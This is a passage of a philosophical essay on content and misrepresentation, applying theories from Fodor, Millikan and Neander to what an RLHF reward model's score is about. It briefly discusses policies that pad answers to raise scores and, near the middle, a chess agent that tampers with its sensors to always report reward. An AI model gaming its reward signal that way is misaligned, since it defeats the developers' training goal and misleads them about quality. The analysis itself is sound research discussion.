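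Retraining can make a reward model rely more on another sign, but this too is compatible with a grasp of quality. In the earlier example of a predictor with a noisy reading of quality, suppose confidence is a second sign, as closely related to quality as length is. The best weights are 0.38 for the reading and 0.25 for each sign. Without length, they rise to 0.43 for the reading and 0.29 for confidence. The predictor relies more on confidence because its reading of quality is still unreliable, just as an examiner who has to ignore handwriting may pay more attention to spelling.

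After Fein and colleagues deleted the length direction, the DeBERTa model scored correct mathematics solutions above wrong ones slightly less than half the time, whether the correct solutions were short or long. This confirms that its apparent skill with long solutions came from their length. The four newer models still ranked the correct solution first on 70% to 85% of problems, so their scores must depend on something else that correlates with correctness. They could be representing what makes a solution good, but a network could also detect arithmetic mistakes without representing a correct solution as better than a wrong one.

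## What it takes to misrepresent something

In a climate with seasons, a tree adds about one ring to its trunk each year, so the number of rings tracks its age. In a very bad year it may add none. A forester who counts 29 rings in a 30-year-old tree and concludes that it is 29 is mistaken, but the rings don't misrepresent its age, because they are just the wood that grew. A map that shows a bridge a mile from where it stands does misrepresent the bridge's location, even if nobody ever consults the map.

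A map can be wrong because it has content, meaning a condition under which it is accurate, and the world may not meet that condition. A tree's rings have no such condition. They vary reliably with the tree's age, which is all that tracking requires. If they varied less reliably, they would track age less well but would not misrepresent it. Philosophers explain this difference by distinguishing two senses of "mean". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, if Colleen's spots mean that she has measles, then she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" has its meaning even when she is well.

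Tracking something, however well, is not enough to represent it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe someone wearing glasses that flip the image entering her eyes left to right. She reaches left for an object on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet her visual states carry as much information about location as anyone else's, because left and right still produce different states, even though those states are swapped. If representing were just carrying information, she would not be misrepresenting anything.

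A map symbol means a bridge because mapmakers and readers have agreed that it does. Not all thoughts can get their content this way, since people need thoughts in order to agree. Philosophers have therefore looked for something that gives a brain state its content without relying on anything that already has content, and error has been the hardest thing for their theories to explain.

### A cow on a dark night

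The simplest theory is that a thought represents horses because horses cause it. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a version based on information. On his later definition, a state indicates that a horse is present only if a horse is present and the probability that it is, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. A state therefore cannot indicate a horse that isn't there, so indication alone cannot explain error.

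Jerry Fodor showed in the 1980s that the simple causal theory has the same trouble. Suppose that a brain state, R, usually occurs in someone when she sees a horse. Fodor's argument, known as the disjunction problem, can be set out in six steps:

1. A state represents whatever causes it. (This is the theory under test.)
2. Horses cause R, and so do cows on dark nights.
3. So R represents that there is a horse or a cow on a dark night.
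4. A cow on a dark night meets that condition, so R is accurate when such a cow causes it.
5. The same reasoning applies to anything else that causes R, so R is never wrong.
6. But people do sometimes mistake cows for horses, so the theory is false.

Even when nobody is mistaken, a thought can also have causes that it does not represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of asking someone what kind of animal is named Fido. The question may make her think of a dog, but her thought does not represent the question. Similarly, a horse causes R by way of reflected light and a pattern on the retina, which are also causes of R.

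One fix is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight and close range. That excludes the cows but not the pattern on the retina, which also causes R in daylight. Fodor also asked why R should represent the same thing at night as it does by day. It might represent horses by day and horses or cows by night, and then it would again be accurate about the cow.

Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, compares the causal connections with each other. R represents horses if it is a law that horses cause R, and if anything else that causes R does so only because horses do. Cows on dark nights cause R only when the person mistakes them for horses, so they wouldn't cause it if horses didn't. Horses, however, would still cause R if better lighting stopped her from mistaking cows for them. The dependence must also hold at a single time. Otherwise the theory would wrongly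 imply that salivation in Pavlov's dogs represents food, since the bell causes salivation only because food did so first.

The main objection is that only the content of R seems to explain this dependence. The natural explanation of why cows cause R only because horses do is that R means "horse" and cows look like horses in the dark, but the theory was supposed to explain why R means "horse". Another problem is that some causes of R don't depend on horses causing it. R is presumably some neurons firing, and a well-placed electrode could make them fire even if horses didn't. Fodor offered his conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary, so a state that an electrode can trigger might get its content in another way. But an electrode could trigger almost any brain state, so the theory would apply to very little.

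Fodor's theory also has difficulty with appearances. Suppose that horses cause a state R only through one look. If horses came to look different, they would no longer cause R, but that look still would. If the look stopped causing R, horses would stop causing it too. By Fodor's test, R represents the look and not the horse. In real perception, many looks and sounds lead to the same state, so there may be no single connection on which all the others depend.

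### The frog and the pellet

Teleosemantic theories take their standard of error from biology. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. On the usual account, this is because natural selection preserved earlier pineal glands for secreting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) stresses that proponents of these theories treat functions as descriptive. Saying that the gland has a function describes its history and doesn't imply that anything ought to happen.

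By 1986 Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Such a state can be wrong, because things can fail to perform their functions. He recognised that certain ocean bacteria pose a difficulty for this view. They contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This is an error if the magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

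The standard case in this debate is a frog that snaps at any small, dark thing that moves past it. In a pond, that thing is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's visual state misrepresents the pellet.

For Ruth Millikan, what the frog's state represents depends on how the frog uses it. The state triggers the mechanism that flicks out the tongue. That mechanism spread because it fed the frog's ancestors, and it fed them only when the state coincided with food. The state therefore represents that there is frog food at that place, and it is wrong when the object there is a pellet. The state doesn't have to be reliable. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn others, who dive for cover. The slap represents danger even if most slaps are false alarms, provided enough earlier slaps coincided with danger to make diving worthwhile.

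Karen Neander starts instead from what the frog's visual system responds to. Natural selection favoured systems that responded to small, dark, moving things, because these were often food. It can't have favoured sensitivity to nutrition itself, because no frog's visual system had it. She concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving, so it is accurate about the pellet. It can still be inaccurate in other cases, such as when a frog with damage to its thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

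| What the frog snaps at | Content is whatever causes the state | Content is frog food (Millikan) | Content is small, dark and moving (Neander) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| A pellet | Accurate | Wrong | Accurate |
| A hand, after brain damage | Accurate | Wrong | Wrong |

Neander's answer fits the way scientists usually explain vision, in which a system represents an object's surface features before any deeper ones. It also gives the more natural result in a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski. His imaginary creatures, the kimu, are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. The mutants enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's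 theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, and no kimu represents red. Pietroski objects that the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them, and that they might not recognise a snorf in plain view.

Millikan accepts that the state represents fewer snorf in that direction. She argues that a state need not be caused by what it represents. Otherwise a tortoise could not think of anything as food, because nutritiousness is invisible. She is surely right about thought in general, since people can think about tomorrow although tomorrow has never caused a thought. Neander avoids the problem by limiting her theory to perception, but this does not explain how any creature comes to represent more than it can detect. Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's state may have no fully determinate content, and that this indeterminacy is mild, like vagueness,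 and probably doesn't extend to human beliefs.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory allows functions to come not only from natural selection but also from learning, a contribution to the system's own survival, or design. The system must produce the relevant outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. The system's internal states must also be related to the world in a way the system can exploit, such as by correlating with it. Critics reply that these requirements are too weak, because too many systems would count as representing things.

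The extra sources matter for anything that did not evolve. Donald Davidson imagined a freak accident in a swamp that creates an exact physical copy of him. The copy would talk just as he did, but it has no history, so on the usual teleosemantic theories none of its states has any content. Many people find this hard to believe. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that, on Shea's view, the copy has no settled content at first but can acquire it by learning from feedback. A neural network could acquire content in the same way.

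### Content as an interpreter's gloss

Frances Egan thinks that the search for a relation that fixes content is misguided. She claims in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. The same kind of state could have had a different content or none. In her view, people attribute content for practical purposes, as a gloss on an explanation that could do without it.

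On this view, a physiologist studying the frog's eye might say the state represents something small, dark and moving, while an ecologist studying the frog's diet might say it represents food. They could agree on everything that causes the state and everything it causes. Whether the frog is wrong about the pellet would then depend on which description someone had a reason to use.

Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends the explanatory role of content and describes Egan's gloss as a way for scientists to market their research. Content seems to explain success, for example. A frog that snaps at flies gets fed while one that snaps at pellets doesn't, and Millikan's theory connects this difference with whether the frog's state is accurate. Egan could reply that the presence or absence of food explains the difference just as well.

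Other critics doubt that the position is stable. Egan holds that the physical states that carry content, the "vehicles", are real, and Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call this an uneasy match with her view of content. If a state has content only because of someone's purposes, it is hard to see what makes it a representation rather than just a state. Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, argues that such a view risks turning into one of its rivals, including the view that content does not exist. One problem is that the interpreter's own purposes have content, and if that content is also only a gloss, someone else has to supply it. This is less of a worry for machines, because people build and interpret them, and a theory of machine content can take human minds as given.

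### Where a trained network could get a function

A neural network has a training history, designers and users, but no ancestors. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary program, SmartCredit. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases, each containing data about a person and the credit score a human assessor had given them. Training adjusted the program's weights to bring its scores closer to the assessors', much as a reward model learns from raters' choices. It now gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness, when the same program could have ended up predicting her politics if it had been trained on other data.

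Cappelen and Dever propose that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of its causal history. They adapt Saul Kripke's theory of language, on which a name refers to a person because a chain of uses leads back to that person, even if current speakers have false beliefs about the person. They think existing theories of this kind fit human beings too closely and must be more abstract to apply to AI. They use teleosemantics and the idea of function to explain how the program applies "high risk" to a particular person.

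If history fixes what SmartCredit's score is about, the features it relies on do not. Even if it marked Lucie down for following fans of French film on Twitter, its score could still be about her credit risk, and could be wrong. It is harder to say where the chain begins, because SmartCredit's only contact with credit risk was through the assessors. Its history leads to their opinions at least as directly as to anyone's actual risk. Those opinions have the same place in the chain as the pattern on the retina does when someone sees a horse.

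#### Selection by the loss

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training gives a language model's internal states the kind of selective history that teleosemantic theories require. This is one of five conditions on representation that they think language models meet. The others are that the states carry information, affect what the model does, support familiar patterns of reasoning, and share a structure with what they represent.

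One example is Othello-GPT, a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Li and colleagues trained separate classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe might succeed by computing the board from a record of the moves. To check this, researchers can edit the activations so that a black square reads as white, then see whether the model's next moves change accordingly. Activations that had no effect on the moves could hardly have the function of guiding them, but if the moves do change as expected, this is strong evidence that the model uses those activations to keep track of the board.

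Training is less clearly a form of selection. In evolution, variants compete and some leave more offspring, whereas training usually adjusts a single network to lower its loss. But many teleosemantic theories already allow functions that come from learning, and Justin Garson has argued that a process can count as selection if it retains some things rather than others, even if it copies none of them. Training probably fits Shea's account better than it fits Neander's definition of biological function, which is stated in terms of genes and ancestors.

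It is harder to say what training selects for, because the loss depends only on how well the output matches the label. Suppose every training photograph of a cow also shows grass, and no other photograph does. A network that detected cows would then have the same loss as one that detected grass. Landau and Keren point out that correlation can't determine what a state represents, and they cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of accidental correlations increases with model size.

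A photograph of a cow on a beach would reveal which feature the network responds to. If it responds only to grass, its state represents grass on a theory like Neander's. On Millikan's approach, its state might instead represent a cow, because the network succeeded in training by matching labels written by people who were looking for cows. It would then misrepresent an empty meadow as containing a cow. This answer holds only if the labels are right. If the labellers sometimes labelled large dogs as cows, success in training depended on matching those mistakes too.

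Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge a similar reason for doubt about language models. Training rewards plausible or pleasing text and puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth. A model might still come to represent the world because doing so helps it produce such text, just as Othello-GPT could use a representation of the board to predict moves.

#### The designers' intentions

The height of a column of mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the same tube can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and people decide which. Similarly, SmartCredit's designers wanted it to measure credit risk, so perhaps that is what its scores represent.

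Dretske suggested that a state gets its content during a period of training, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things cause it, and that it misrepresents when something else causes it later. Fodor objected that even if only horses caused a state R during training, a cow seen on a dark night would have caused it too. What the learner acquired therefore fits "horse or cow on a dark night" as well as it fits "horse". The teacher may have meant "horse", but appealing to that intention explains one mind's content by another's.

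That is a serious objection to a theory of where all content comes from. It matters less for a network, whose content could derive from people's intentions, as a map's does. But things can acquire this kind of content very easily. A mood ring changes colour with the temperature of the wearer's finger, and its maker sells it as a guide to the wearer's feelings. If it turns the colour for "calm" while she is furious, the reading is wrong, although nothing inside the ring represents moods. The ring would work the same way if the maker sold it as a thermometer.

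Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, discusses a more demanding kind of representation, in which a failure must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. The designers' intentions don't make a failure count in this way. They also reveal little about the inside of a network. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit that outputs 13,483 and asks what that number means, and the bank replies that it doesn't mean anything by itself.

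#### The use of the output

The bank uses the score to decide whether to lend. On a theory like Millikan's, the score would represent whatever must be true for such decisions to succeed in the way they have in the past, presumably something about whether the applicant will repay. The use must have a history in which selection or learning fitted the signal's producer and user to each other, so a purpose that someone has only just thought of is not enough.

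Content that depends on how outsiders use the scores can change while the network stays the same. If an insurer bought the scores to predict car accidents and refined its use of them over many years, the scores might acquire a second content. Egan could accept this, but it is awkward for anyone who wants content to explain how the network works. Use inside the network is more stable, because later layers always process the output of earlier ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect a state's content with its causes and effects in the algorithm the network carries out. They warn that if the standards for carrying out an algorithm are too loose, a network may seem to represent too many things.

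Whether an output is a misrepresentation can depend on which of these sources of function fixes its content. Suppose a human assessor would also have given Lucie 550, out of prejudice against her neighbourhood, but she would have repaid in full. If selection by the loss fixes the score's content, 550 may be an accurate prediction of the assessor's verdict. If the designers' intentions or the bank's use of the score fixes it, SmartCredit has misrepresented a reliable borrower. Examining the network more closely would not show which interpretation is right, because its weights and activations are the same on both.

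## What a reward model's score could be about

A reward model's score raises the same problem as Lucie's 550. Suppose someone asks how to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. One response gives the rule (subtract 32, then multiply by five ninths) and an example (68°F is 20°C) in 40 words. Another gives the same rule and example but is 400 words long, mostly about the lives of Fahrenheit and Celsius and the importance of accurate measurement. The reward model scores the long response 2.0 and the short one 1.0. Assume the short response is better, since the person only wanted to convert a temperature.

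The raters' opinion of the two answers can vary while the texts, the network and the scores stay the same. In one possible case, 73% of the raters read both answers carefully, pick the long one and stand by their choice. In another, 73% would pick the short one, but nobody has asked them about this pair. In a third, 73% pick the long one after a quick skim, but most of them would change their minds if they read both answers carefully.

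The score could be about the length of the response, the chance that these raters pick it, their judgement that it is better, its actual quality, or nothing. For each reading, the table shows what condition the two scores must meet to be accurate, and whether they meet it.

| What the scores are about | They are accurate if | Raters chose the long answer and stand by it | Raters would have chosen the short answer | Raters chose the long answer in haste and would retract |
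|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The long answer has more words | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Raters' choices | About 73% of these raters pick the long answer | Accurate | Wrong | Accurate |
| Raters' judgement | These raters judge the long answer better | Accurate | Wrong | Accurate about their first judgement, wrong about their considered one |
| Quality | The long answer is better | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
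| Nothing | There is no such condition | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The quality row is based on the assumption that careful raters can be wrong about which answer is better. If the better answer is simply the one careful raters would choose, then quality and considered judgement are the same thing, and the first verdict in that row should be "accurate".

### Length and other features of the text

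The argument that the score represents length starts from what causes the score. If a reward model can distinguish good answers from bad ones only by their length, then on a theory like Neander's its case is like the frog's, and its score represents length.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander adds a condition for systems that respond to one thing by means of another. The visual system responds to a chair by responding to the light it reflects. The resulting state represents the chair because responding to the light is a means of responding to the chair, and not the reverse. Similarly, if a reward model responds to quality partly by responding to length, a theory like Neander's could allow its score to be about quality. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested usually scored a correct solution above a wrong one of similar length, so their scores are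 unlikely to be about length alone.

A defender of this reading could include in the content every other feature of the text that affects the score. The content would then be whatever function of the text the network computes, and no response could get a wrong score, which is the disjunction problem again. To allow for error, the theory has to specify one feature that the network is supposed to respond to. For example, if a network were supposed to respond to length but estimated it by counting paragraphs, it would overestimate the length of a 40-word answer with every sentence on its own line.

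Geiger and colleagues describe a similar error in a network that nearly carries out an algorithm for telling whether two things are the same, but occasionally treats different inputs as matching. They find it natural to call this misrepresentation, and suggest that it may help explain why the network outputs the wrong label. The padded answer involves no such mistake about length, because it really is ten times as long as the other one.

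### Why mistaken labels favour predicted choice

Descriptions of reward models often don't distinguish between how good a response is and whether people chose it. Lambert writes that the model outputs the probability that a response is "of high quality", and explains in brackets that this means the chosen answer in a pair. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) distinguishes the function developers want, which returns how good a response is, from the only data they have, which is people's rankings of pairs.

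A reward model's training loss measures how well its scores fit the recorded labels, even when those labels differ from the raters' judgements. Suppose every rater judges the shorter of two answers better, but a fault in the interface records 73 of 100 choices as choices of the longer one. A network that scores the long answer one point higher has an average loss of 0.58 on these labels. A network that scores the short answer one point higher agrees with every rater but has an average loss of 1.04. Training would push the second network towards the scores of the first.

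Philosophers of biology decide what such a process selects for by asking which effect explains the selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured them for pumping, because only pumping helped animals survive. Training likewise selects weights for how well they match the labels, because a match lowers the loss whether or not the label is right. Tracking quality lowers the loss only when it helps to match labels. If training gives a network's states their functions, as Goldstein and Levinstein argue, the function of the score is to predict recorded choices.

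Cappelen and Dever consider mistaken labels in the case of a program called SmartCredit. A programmer, Pat, labels thousands of past borrowers as high or low risk, and mistakenly marks three people who repaid their loans, A, B and C, as high risk. If the program's output is about whatever property all the cases with the same label share, it could be about being "high risk or one of A, B, and C". If it is about the property Pat meant to mark, it is about being high risk. For a reward model, the first principle favours predicted choice, since the chosen responses may have nothing in common except that raters chose them. The second favours quality, or the raters' opinion of it, because raters mean to mark which response is better.

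Some of Pat's cases are fictional, so there is no fact about whether the borrower would have repaid. Pat's labels for those cases record only what Pat thinks. Much of the data for reward models may be like this. If neither of two poems about a goldfish is really better, a rater's choice between them can't be a mistake about quality, and the score can only be about choices or judgements.

Cappelen and Dever suggest settling such questions by asking which theory of content would give the people interpreting the system the most knowledge. A developer who takes a higher score to mean a better response will usually be right about ordinary responses, but often wrong about responses from a policy that has learned to pad. For those, she might learn more by treating the score as a forecast of what raters would pick. On this principle, the content of the score could change when the policy changes,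 even if the reward model stays the same. They accept this kind of dependence for SmartCredit, whose content in one example varies with how many applicants speculate in bitcoin. This dependence complicates any attempt to explain a policy's padding by what the reward model represents.

The content of a reward model's score might also depend on the choice of loss. When a network lowers the probability it assigns to a true case from 0.01 to 0.001, the logarithmic loss that reward models use rises by half, while the Brier score, which squares the errors, rises by less than 2%. Networks trained on the two losses might therefore make different compromises and, in principle, represent different things. For a reward model, the difference matters only where the network can't match the proportions in the raters' judgements, since both losses are lowest when it does.

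#### A forecast that can be wrong after perfect training

Reward models are trained only to predict raters' choices, but even ideal training can leave a model wrong about a pair, so predicted choice is not too easy a standard. Suppose there is also a medium answer of 150 words. Raters prefer the long answer to the short one, the short one to the medium one, and the medium one to the long one, each time by 60 to 40. The training data compare the medium answer with each of the others, but not the long answer with the short one.

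The best fit then puts the short answer 0.41 above the medium one and the medium one 0.41 above the long one. The model predicts that 69% of raters would pick the short answer over the long one, but 60% would pick the long one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses are sampled for the training data. So a score can misrepresent raters' choices even when there is no fault in the labels or the training.

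### The judgement behind the click

Developers collect raters' clicks to find out what the raters think, so perhaps the score is about the raters' judgement. In most pairs of responses, the rater's judgement explains the click, and a network may predict clicks well because it has learned what raters tend to approve of.

A reward model usually scores a response before any rater has seen it, so a rater's judgement or choice about that response can't have caused the score. A purely causal theory of representation therefore can't explain how the score could represent either one. That requires a theory like Millikan's, on which a state can represent something that never causes it.

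Representing someone else's judgement, which is itself a representation, may also seem too sophisticated for a reward model. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea (2012) notes that people often regard representing representations as a particularly sophisticated achievement, but he argues that even reward prediction errors do it. These are brain signals that register the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. If he is right, sophistication is no reason to rule out that a reward model's score is about human judgements. But those signals concern expectations in the same brain, so his argument doesn't directly support content about other people's opinions.

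The harder problem is which judgement the score is about. When raters hastily choose the long answer, the labels record only their first verdict, not the one they might reach on reflection. A network trained on many such labels learns to predict first verdicts, and would have a higher loss if it predicted considered ones. Developers may well want the score to represent the considered judgement, but then the score's content comes from their intentions and not from the training.

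Labels also don't show what people were judging. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares two accounts of how people choose between two stretches of an agent's behaviour. The first is that they compare the total reward in each stretch. The second is that they compare regret, which is how far each stretch falls short of the best the agent could have done. Across 1,812 choices, the regret account predicted people's choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. The two accounts agree when people compare two complete answers to the same question, because the best possible answer is the same for both. In other tasks, a developer who assumed the wrong account would fit the labels fairly well but still be mistaken about what people had judged.

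### What developers use the score for

Developers use the score to select good responses and to train policies, and seldom as a forecast of clicks. This use helps determine what the score is about if a state's content depends partly on what a system is set up to do with it, which Landau and Keren take to be one of the main lessons of teleosemantics.

On Millikan's theory, the frog's state represents food because the frog benefits from food, not from the light reflected by a fly or the image on its retina. A reward model's score would likewise represent quality, because users benefit from high-scoring responses when those responses are good. Someone who wants to convert a temperature isn't helped by the response's word count or a rater's click. The reward model would therefore be wrong about the padded answer, whatever the raters thought of it.

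A high score for padding raises the same dispute as the frog snapping at a pellet. The score is accurate if it is about what the network responds to, but an error if it is about what the score is useful for. Fodor objected that if flies and small, dark, moving things always go together in the frog's pond, biology doesn't favour either description of what the frog detects. The usual reply is to ask which property explains why the trait was selected, as with the heart. That doesn't settle the matter for the frog, because both properties played a causal role. The frog fed on flies, and it caught them by detecting small, dark, moving things.

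Unlike the frog, a reward model is selected in two stages, by different standards. Training adjusts its weights to match the labels, including the mistaken ones. Developers then choose between finished reward models and keep those that produce good policies. They might discard a model that predicts every label if its policy annoyed users. We therefore can't determine whether the score is about predicted choice or quality without a theory of content that specifies which stage of selection counts.

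The argument from use also depends on how developers decide that a policy is good. OpenAI's main evidence for InstructGPT was that contractors preferred its responses. If the final evaluators like padding as much as the original raters did, a reward model that favours padding will pass this test. It then succeeds because evaluators pick the responses it favours, so on Millikan's theory its score represents something much closer to predicted choice. The argument supports the claim that the score represents quality only if developers also keep or reject reward models on other grounds, such as whether people who read the answers can convert a temperature.

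### Scores without a zero

The lack of a natural zero suggests an objection to the quality reading. If 2.0 represented one amount of quality, 102 would represent another, and the training data doesn't determine which amount the answer is supposed to have. The score therefore doesn't represent any amount of quality, so it can't be too high.

One reply is that the two scores together can still represent a comparison, since adding the same constant to both doesn't change which is higher. If a higher score represents a better response, the reward model misrepresents the two answers by putting them in the wrong order.

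A conventional zero doesn't stop a number from representing an amount either. The zeros of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are both conventions, and a thermometer that reads 25°C in a room at 20°C is still wrong. What the scores lack is an agreed zero, and developers can supply one. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), raters may also reject all the responses on offer. Rejection acts as an extra option with a fixed score of 0, so a response scores above 0 if it exceeds the standard of acceptability for that prompt. With two responses, the chance that a rater picks the long one is

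P(long) = e^(r(long)) / (1 + e^(r(long)) + e^(r(short)))

where the 1 stands for rejecting both. With scores of 2 and 1, 67% of raters pick the long answer, 24% pick the short one and 9% reject both. With scores of −1 and −2, the gap is the same, but 24% pick the long answer, 9% pick the short one and 67% reject both. The share of rejections therefore fixes the zero, and a single score can be too high.

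The size of the gap between two scores is a bigger problem for the quality reading than the missing zero is. If two answers are identical except for an obvious typo in one, and 99% of raters pick the clean one, the best-fitting gap is 4.6. If one answer instead contains a serious error that few raters notice, and only 60% pick the correct one, the gap is 0.41, even though the difference in quality is much larger. The gap measures how consistently people choose one answer over the other. It would also measure how much better they find that answer if each choice reflected a fixed reward plus random error of the same typical size, as *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* assumes. These two pairs make that assumption doubtful, at least for quality.

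Reading the score as a prediction of choice has neither problem. This reading needs only the difference between two scores, which is the log odds that one response is chosen over the other. A defender of the quality reading can avoid these problems by claiming only that a higher score represents a better response, without saying how much better.

### Reward as evidence and reward as the goal

On the readings so far, the score describes a response, but reinforcement learning also uses it as a target. Lambert and colleagues note that reward functions can have a clear notion of success in the control problems that much of reinforcement learning grew out of. If the task is to use as little energy as possible, energy use can define the reward, and there is no further standard by which the reward could be wrong. On a constitutive reading of reward, the score sets the goal in this way, while on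 an evidential reading it is only a sign of how good something is.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If its goal is the reward itself, a sufficiently intelligent agent could do just as well by altering its sensors so that they always report 1. An agent that aims to win, and treats the reward only as evidence about which positions are wins, would gain nothing by doing this. They compare this with Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that offers the most pleasant delusions, which an agent would enter if it pursued reward but not if it cared about the state of the world.

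Treating the reward as evidence about true value changes what an agent does only if something in the system can treat a reward as misleading. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that uses each reward to update its beliefs about true value but never doubts that the reward is accurate. They prove that it assigns every action the same value as an agent that simply pursues reward does. To get different behaviour, they forbid any action after which the rewards the agent expects to observe differ from the rewards its beliefs about true value would predict.

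Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, show how a system could do this. They treat a reward function written by a designer as an observation about the reward she intended "rather than the definition". A designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target and keep off the grass. She tests it in places without lava, so she never thinks to penalise lava. The robot should infer that she might have meant to, because a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests. They assume that

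P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(k × average intended reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

where k measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. By inverting this formula, the robot works out which intentions are compatible with what she wrote, then avoids actions that some of them would count as very bad. In one simulated test, two sensors that had always agreed began to conflict, so that some squares looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A robot that took the written reward literally went to those squares. The robot that treated it as evidence went to a target that both sensors recognised.

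A padded answer resembles one of the ambiguous squares. If long answers in the training data usually covered more, the labels fit a reward for coverage about as well as a reward for length. A system that used this robot's method would detect that the two rewards score the 400-word answer differently, and would choose a response that scored well on both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds with rewards that a designer wrote, so how well the method would work for a score learned from raters is uncertain.

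In ordinary RLHF, developers treat the score as evidence when they penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Apart from that penalty, the optimisation has no means of correcting for errors in the score, so it favours the padded answer over the short one. Any error lies in the developers' choice of target.

Even on the evidential reading, evidence can mislead without misrepresenting anything. A tree with a missing ring, for example, can mislead a forester about its age without misrepresenting it. Likewise, the padded answer's score can mislead a developer about the answer's quality even if the score accurately represents raters' choices or represents nothing.

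### Whether the score needs any content

The arguments from the loss and from use both assume that the score represents something, and concern only what it represents. Wu argues that teleosemantics in general has this limit, since it explains what determines a state's content in a system that already uses representations. On Wu's view, using it to explain how a system comes to represent anything at all presupposes the kind of organised use that needs explaining.

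Radical enactivists think that cognitive science should give up representation, and they often cite perception and the control of action as examples that don't need it. *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022) replies that research on action control uses reinforcement learning algorithms, which can be given a representational interpretation. This is a modest claim, because a process that allows such an interpretation may not require it. Someone who thinks a reward model's score has no content can't call it false, but they can still explain how padding raises it and how training then makes responses longer, and they can say that the result is bad for users.

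Unlike tree rings, the score comes from a process that people built to fit it to something, and the best candidate for that something is the raters' choices. This reading explains the size of the gaps between scores, doesn't require a zero point, and still allows the score to be wrong. It implies that the padded answer's high score is a misrepresentation only if the raters would have picked the short answer. If they picked the long one, even in a hurry, the score is accurate, and a developer who concludes that the long answer is better is the one making the mistake.

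The score can still be about quality because people use it to measure quality, in the way that a mood ring's colour is about its wearer's mood. On that reading, the high score is wrong in all three versions of the case. But this content comes from the people who use the score, and would be the same even if the network only counted words.

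## The argument that there is no error about value without a representation of value

If a reward model only counted words, a padded answer would mislead any developer who used the score to measure quality. But it is tempting to reply that the network itself would have made no mistake about quality, because it gave a high number to a long text and never does anything else. The reply relies on an argument with three steps:

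1. A state is in error about value only if it represents something as having value.
2. A reward model that scores by length tracks length and does not represent value.
3. So its high score for a padded answer is not an error about value.

This argument is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any philosopher. Cappelen and Dever make a related point about a network that gives a stop sign some other label. This is a misclassification, they note, only if the network was a stop-sign detector. If it was detecting some pattern that most stop signs have and this one lacks, its output may have been correct.

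The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the padded answer's score is an error about value must reject a premise. Representing one answer as better than another counts as representing value. Even if the conclusion is true, the score could be wrong about something else, such as which answer raters would pick, and training a policy on the score could still be bad for users.

Length is only an example of a non-evaluative feature. Newer reward models respond to much more than length, but someone could rewrite premise 2 with a longer list of features. This leaves open whether sensitivity to such features can ever amount to representing value, and premise 1 has separate difficulties.

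### Four things people call errors

Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for a state to represent a property while a system performs a task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Premise 1, that only a state that represents value can misrepresent it, is close to the converse of the third condition. This is hard to deny, because a map of Oslo that contains errors still represents Oslo. But people also use "error" for faults that are not misrepresentations, and some of these faults may concern value.

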